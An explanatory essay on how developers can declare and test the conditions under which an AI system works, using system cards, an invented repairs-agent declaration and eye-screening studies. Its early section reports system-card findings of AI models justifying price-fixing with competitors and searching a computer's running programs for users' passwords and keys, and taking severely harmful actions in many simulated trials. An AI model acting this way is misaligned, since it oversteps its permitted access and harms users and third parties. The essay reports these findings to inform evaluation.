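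Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance due by September 2027, according to Tuan and Sanyal. By contrast, in April 2026 US federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk.

### System cards as declarations

Developers of leading models already publish long documents called system cards, which report how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic cites two examples of troubling behaviour from its system cards. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices with competitors, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview took reckless actions such as searching a computer's running programs for users' passwords and keys.

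Findings like these show that a behaviour is possible, but they do not form an operating envelope. A company that wants to use Claude Fable 5 for pricing cannot tell from one simulation which situations are safe. A card could support a narrower claim if it gave the condition, number of trials and failure rate for each finding.

The incidents in the cybersecurity tests involved worse behaviour than the cards had reported. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model in an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. A card listing untested combinations of conditions would have been a better guide to that risk, although a developer can list only the gaps it has thought of.

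Anthropic has since tested that combination in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These results are closer to what a declaration needs because they give a rate for a specific model under a specific condition. Anthropic says it is unsure how well they predict real-world behaviour.

A company that deploys a model needs more than a good card. Hsu and colleagues would accept the card as evidence in a declaration but never as a substitute for one, because the company's own tools, data and permissions help determine what can go wrong.

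### A sample declaration

The example below is an invented agent that arranges repairs for a housing association's tenants. Its declaration has separate categories for limits that software enforces, conditions the developer has measured, conditions that people rate, and conditions whose effect is unknown.

The agent can recognise some of the unknown conditions, such as a photograph or a message in another language, and respond when one arrives. It cannot recognise when a tenant is playing down a danger, so a default action for that condition has to apply to every request.

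Version 3.2 of the repairs agent arranges non-emergency repairs by text message, in English. This declaration expires after three months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, tools or instructions.

| Condition | Limit and evidence | Action at or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced: access and spending | The agent can open only the record of the tenant who has logged in, and can order repairs of up to £250. It has no tool for changing a tenancy. | Software blocks the action and records the attempt. |
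| Measured: length of conversation | Up to 40 messages. In 1,000 test requests within this limit, the agent chose the wrong trade or the wrong priority in 28. The developer claims an error rate of no more than 4%. | A member of staff takes over at message 41. |
| Rated: hazard in the home | Levels 0 to 2 on a five-level written scale. Two surveyors independently gave the same level to 182 of 200 requests. The agent recognised 194 of 200 other requests that surveyors had placed at level 3 or 4. | The agent gives the emergency number and transfers the tenant to the duty officer. |
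| Unknown but recognisable: photographs and other languages | Not tested. | The agent orders nothing and passes the request to staff the same day. |
| Unknown and not recognisable: a tenant who understates a danger or their own distress | Not tested. | Every reply includes the emergency number and an offer to speak to a person. Staff also phone a random 5% of tenants within a day, to learn how often this happens. |

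## How can a claim be tested when its conditions can only be judged?

The repairs agent may handle only hazards that surveyors would rate from 0 to 2. Suppose it books a routine visit for a leak that turns out to be dripping into a fuse box. The developer can reply that the hazard was a level 3, so the request was outside the envelope and the failure does not count. The developer may be right, but nobody would have rechecked the rating if the visit had gone well. A developer who rechecks only the failures can make a poor system look safe.

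### What relabelling does to a failure rate

Suppose a system accepts 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 are truly inside its envelope, and it fails on nine of them (1%). The other 100 are outside, but the envelope monitor let them in, and the system fails on 20 of them (20%). The failure rate depends on which cases the developer counts:

| Cases counted | Failures | Cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
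| Every accepted case | 29 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Only cases inside the envelope | 9 | 900 | 1.0% |
| Every accepted case except the 20 failures outside | 9 | 980 | 0.9% |

Users experience the first rate, because nobody warned them about the 100 cases that should not have been let in. The second rate fairly measures performance inside the envelope, but to calculate it the developer has to find all 100 outside cases, including the 80 that went well. The third rate, which results from relabelling, keeps those 80 successes and drops the 20 failures, so it is lower than the system's true failure rate inside its envelope.

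A developer can report the third rate without lying. The 20 relabelled failures really were outside the envelope, but the developer should have applied the same rule to the other 980 cases. This mistake also makes a worse monitor look better. If the monitor had let in 500 outside cases instead of 100, users would have seen 109 failures in 1,400 cases, or 7.8%. After relabelling, the developer would report nine in 1,300, or 0.7%.

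### Classifying cases before anyone knows the results

The remedy is to decide whether each case is inside the envelope without knowing how it turned out. The developer first writes the inclusion rule, dates it and gives a copy to someone outside the company. The rule should also cover awkward cases, such as those with missing records.

People independent of the developer then classify every case, or a random sample, with successes and failures mixed together. They should see only what was available when the system had to act. A dashcam clip that shows the crash reveals the outcome, so it has to end earlier, and clips of uneventful drives have to be cut in the same way.

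The developer also publishes the raters' disagreements. Suppose two raters classify 1,000 cases as inside or outside the envelope. Both put 850 inside, including eight failures, and both put 90 outside. They disagree about the other 60, which include six failures. If a critic counts only the six disputed failures as inside, the failure rate is 14 in 856, or 1.6%. If the developer counts only the 54 disputed successes as inside, it is eight in 904, or 0.9%. Both rates are consistent with a claim of "no more than 2%", but only the developer's is consistent with "no more than 1%", so the test cannot settle that claim.

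Testers need cases from both sides of the boundary. If the system fails on 1% of cases well inside the boundary, 8% just inside and 9% just outside, the boundary is too generous, even if the average failure rate inside meets the declared limit. If it fails on 1% in all three groups, the developer is probably refusing cases for no benefit. Testers can also use the outside cases to measure how many the monitor lets in. Where a failure could hurt someone, they can run the cases in simulation or with a person ready to take over.

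Finally, the developer states what result would refute the claim. For a declared failure rate of 1%, that result might be 15 or more failures in 900 inside cases, which would happen about 4% of the time if the true rate were 1%. This rule is lenient, because a system with a true rate of 1.5% would often pass. A stricter rule requires the test to rule out any rate above 1% with 95% confidence, which allows at most three failures in 900. The developer has to choose between the rules before the test, because a system that failed nine times would pass under the first and fail under the second.

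### What a test without failures proves

A system may get through a whole test without failing. If its chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can claim a failure rate below about 1%, and after 3,000 trials, below about 0.1%.

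The trials have to be independent. Ten photographs each of 30 patients do not count as 300 trials, because whatever makes one photograph of a patient hard to read may affect the other nine.

The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. Suppose 290 of the 300 trials took place in clear air and ten in fog. The failure rate for that mix is below about 1%, but the ten fog trials, even with no failures, rule out only failure rates above about 26% in fog. If half of next winter's drives are in fog, the 1% bound no longer applies. If the test included no snow, it puts no limit on the failure rate in snow.

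### Image quality as a condition

Automated eye screening shows how these rules work, and what happens when researchers leave refused inputs out of the results. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Screening staff photograph the back of each eye, and a person or a program looks for signs of damage. The photograph has to be good enough to grade, but there is no unit for measuring that. Cataracts, small pupils and poor focus can spoil the photograph.

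Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a program called IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten US primary care offices. IDx-DR became the first AI system the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result.

The trial followed much of the procedure above. IDx, the system's developer, paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the images and results until the end. Office staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took better pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded those pictures without seeing IDx-DR's answers. The researchers had set an advance target of 85% for sensitivity, the share of diseased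 patients that the system detects, and the result had to rule out anything below 75%.

They had also fixed the rule for refusals. The software checked each set of photographs for focus, colour, exposure and the area in view. If it rejected three sets, staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. The system refused the patient only if those attempts also failed. It refused 33 (4%) of the 852 patients who had a reference grade.

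### Three sensitivities from one test

Suppose 100 patients have the disease. The system accepts 90 of them and detects 81. Its sensitivity depends on what one assumes about the ten it refused. The specialist readers found disease in ten of the 33 patients whom IDx-DR refused, so the same calculation is possible for the real trial:

| How refused patients count | Invented example | IDx-DR trial |
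|---|---|---|
| Left out | 81 of 90 (90%) | 173 of 198 (87%) |
| As missed cases | 81 of 100 (81%) | 173 of 208 (83%) |
| As found, because a doctor examines all of them | 91 of 100 (91%) | 183 of 208 (88%) |

The first figure describes the software when it gives an answer. The second applies to a clinic that sends refused patients home without follow-up, and the third to a clinic that makes sure they all see a specialist. If refusals count as misses, IDx-DR falls short of its 85% goal, but its result still rules out 75%.

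The third figure comes with more unnecessary referrals. IDx-DR wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 accepted patients who did not have the disease, or 10.5%. If the clinic also sends every refused patient to a specialist, it refers another 23 people without the disease, and the share of people without the disease who are referred rises to 13.7%.

### Refusals in Thai clinics

Google had more trouble with refusals when clinics in Thailand used its eye-screening system. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of the clinics. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that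 the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the image. The study was not designed to measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the nurses or the software were right about those images. But it did show that a refusal can make a patient miss a day of work, even though it looks like the cautious choice in a test report.

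*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported accuracy figures from nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, while specialists who checked the same images detected 84.8%. The study excluded patients if staff could not photograph either eye, and the system referred those with ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) puts the share of rejected images in this study at 8% to 39%. Because that range is so wide, a clinic needs to know its own likely rejection rate as well as the system's sensitivity.

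### The same product in another clinic

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system's use with 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Germany. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 92 of them (10.5%), and the system refused to give a result for another 228 (26.1%). In total, more than a third of the patients got no result, compared with 4% in the American trial.

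Much of this difference may come from the protocol. The German researchers wanted to imitate a busy clinic, so they used no eye drops and allowed no retakes after a refusal. In the American trial, only 64.7% of patients got through on the first attempt, close to the 63.4% who got a result in Germany. The German patients were in hospital and probably had more advanced disease, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

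The photographer's skill also mattered. On a medical student's first day of taking photographs, the system refused 46.9% of the patients, and by the fourth day it refused none. After a break of more than six months, the rate rose to 18.8%. A declaration that covers "images of sufficient quality" should therefore state how many attempts staff may make, whether they may use drops, and how much training they need.

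Many of the German patients who most needed a result did not get one. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye. Even if IDx-DR had detected all the remaining cases, it would have found only 63% of the group, whereas its sensitivity for severe disease among the patients it accepted was 94.4%.

The pattern was similar in Liberia, where Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested a smartphone-based camera with built-in AI on hospital outpatients (*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*). Staff could not photograph 232 of the 1,589 adults, nearly all because of dense cataracts. Human graders found no usable picture of either eye for another 159 people. Among the 80 participants who already knew they had diabetes, 35% had no gradable eye.

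The published sensitivity of 90.9% was calculated without any of these people. It is also based on only 11 patients with the disease, ten of whom the system detected, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 58.7% to 100%.

Data from Sam and colleagues can also be used to check the assumption that every refused patient sees a doctor. Staff referred 739 people for a full examination because of unusable photographs or other findings, and only 218 (29.5%) went. If the ten refused patients in the invented example attended at the same rate, about three would get a diagnosis, and the sensitivity would fall from 91% to 84%. The 81 patients with a positive result would also benefit from screening only if they kept their appointments.

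Studies commonly leave refused patients out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review of screening in poorer countries that found about 31 studies had excluded ungradable images.

### Eight systems, two pass lists

The largest independent comparison so far shows how much the choice can matter. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Human graders had already assessed the images, and the companies never saw the grades.

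The researchers counted a system's refusal as a positive result, because a person would then look at the images. This suits a programme with human graders, but it means a system could reach 100% sensitivity by refusing every patient. Sensitivity is therefore informative only alongside the share of patients the system flagged unnecessarily.

Rudnicka and colleagues calculated each sensitivity twice. They first left out visits whose images the human graders had found ungradable, then counted those visits as cases the system should have flagged.

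| System | Sensitivity without ungradable visits | Sensitivity with ungradable visits | Flagged among visits that needed no referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 13.5% |
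| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 24.6% |

The English screening programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity. Six of the eight systems meet that standard in the first column of results, but only three do in the second, although the software and photographs are the same. The gap is wider for older patients, who are more likely to have cataracts. For patients aged 75 and over, MONA's sensitivity falls from 76.2% to 59.1%.

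Despite the low figures, all eight systems flagged at least 95.8% of cases at the most serious stage, and most of their misses were mild cases. The eight may not be typical, because 17 of the 25 companies the researchers invited, including the maker of IDx-DR, did not take part.

### Who decides whether an image is good enough?

A low refusal rate can be a bad sign. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes an Indian health centre where human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The software refused only four of the 50 and gave results for the other 46. Some of those results may have been correct, but nobody could check them against the photographs.

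Google's system in India classified 20.9% of images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for specialists (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). The developers deliberately made the system stricter so that it would diagnose from better images.

In a study in Dominica, *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (2023), the researchers excluded a patient if a human grader who had not seen the AI's answers could not read either eye. This meant that patients could not be excluded because the AI had misjudged them. In normal use, however, the software checks each picture and asks for another if the quality is low, and the researchers did not use that function. They therefore tested the system inside an envelope set by a person, while a clinic would rely on one set by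 the software.

A test should admit cases by the same rule the system will apply in use. People should also classify the cases without seeing the results, so readers can learn how many bad images the software accepts and how many good ones it rejects.

### Staged conditions and field samples

Developers can wait for difficult conditions to occur or create them. If thick fog occurs on one drive in 200, a developer of automated vehicles needs about 60,000 ordinary drives to get 300 foggy ones. In a fog chamber, the developer can make 300 runs far sooner, at known densities on both sides of the limit, and repeat any with surprising results. But the developer also chooses the targets, the lighting and the fog, and chamber fog may differ from natural fog, just as rain from sprinklers differs from natural rain.

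Staged results can be too favourable. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images, ten percentage points more than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues think that less experienced photographers and a less selective group of patients explain part of the drop. Another likely cause is that the trial's specialist photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the system analysed. In the laboratory, people and software had judged the same images, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss.

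Testers can also sample real cases but collect more of the rare ones. Partway through the IDx-DR trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed enough diseased patients to measure sensitivity. About half of the 198 diseased patients came in this way. The protocol had allowed for this step, and a statistician who could not see the results decided when to take it. The analysis corrected for the altered mix of patients when estimating how often the system was right about healthy ones. A vehicle developer could similarly send out more cars on mornings when forecasters expect fog, then weight the results by how common fog is.

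Staged tests are better for locating the boundary because the developer can vary one condition at a time. Field samples show how often cases cross it, and they can include problems that nobody thought to stage, such as a nurse working in a dim room.

### Monitoring after release

Pre-release test results go out of date as clinics replace cameras, train new staff and see different patients. To check Google's system in use, researchers drew about 400 images at random each quarter. Brant and colleagues analysed the images from Google's largest partner, a group of Indian eye hospitals that had used the system on more than 600,000 patients. Three ophthalmologists graded each image. Random samples protect against relabelling because they contain successes as well as failures, unlike a file of complaints.

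The system referred all 146 patients with severe disease in the sample of 4,537, so Brant and colleagues report that it missed 0%. By the 3/n rule, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/146, or about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease since 2019. If it missed 2%, it failed to refer about 450 more.

That would still be a very good record, but the bound covers only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, because the researchers excluded the rest. The system may do worse on images on which specialists disagree.

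A developer should also monitor the refusal rate, which is easy because it needs no expert grading. If the rate at one clinic jumps from 10% to 25%, the camera may need repair. If it drops to almost nothing after an update, the software may have started to accept pictures that it should refuse. The developer should break the rate down by age, because the effect of an ageing population could otherwise be mistaken for a fault. Google's system rated 32.5% of images from patients over 60 ungradable, but only 14.9% of those from younger patients.

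### Does human judgement make the test subjective?

A critic could object that the envelope is only a matter of opinion if people decide which cases are inside it. People do disagree about image quality. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader found 105 images ungradable, but the other two graders both considered 30 of them gradable. People are also not always better judges than software. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), a panel reviewed a sample of images on which Thai graders and Google's software had disagreed about quality, and sided with the software 70.9% of the time.

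But raters who don't know the results can't favour the developer by moving failures out of the envelope. Suppose they misclassify a random 10% of the 1,000 cases in the first example. They would then place 810 cases that belong in the envelope and ten that don't inside it, with about ten failures among them. The measured failure rate would be 1.2%, slightly worse than the true 1.0%, whereas relabelling made the rate look better. Random errors usually count against the developer, which gives it a reason to write a clearer rule.

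Testers can also calculate how much the doubtful cases could change the result. In the IDx-DR trial, 40 patients had no reference grade, so Abràmoff and colleagues calculated what would happen if the system had been wrong about all of them. Its sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, with a lower confidence limit of 76.7%, still above the 75% that the trial had to rule out. Readers can accept that conclusion without trusting anyone's opinion of those 40 patients.

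The objection is stronger when all the raters make the same error, such as overlooking distress that users express indirectly. Hiding the results from the raters does not prevent such errors, but a second panel trained elsewhere might notice them.

If the disputed cases could change the verdict, the developer has to report that the test did not settle the claim. It can then collect more cases, rewrite the rule and test again on new cases, or limit the declaration to cases on which raters agree. If it limits the declaration, it also has to publish how many people the extra refusals leave without an answer.
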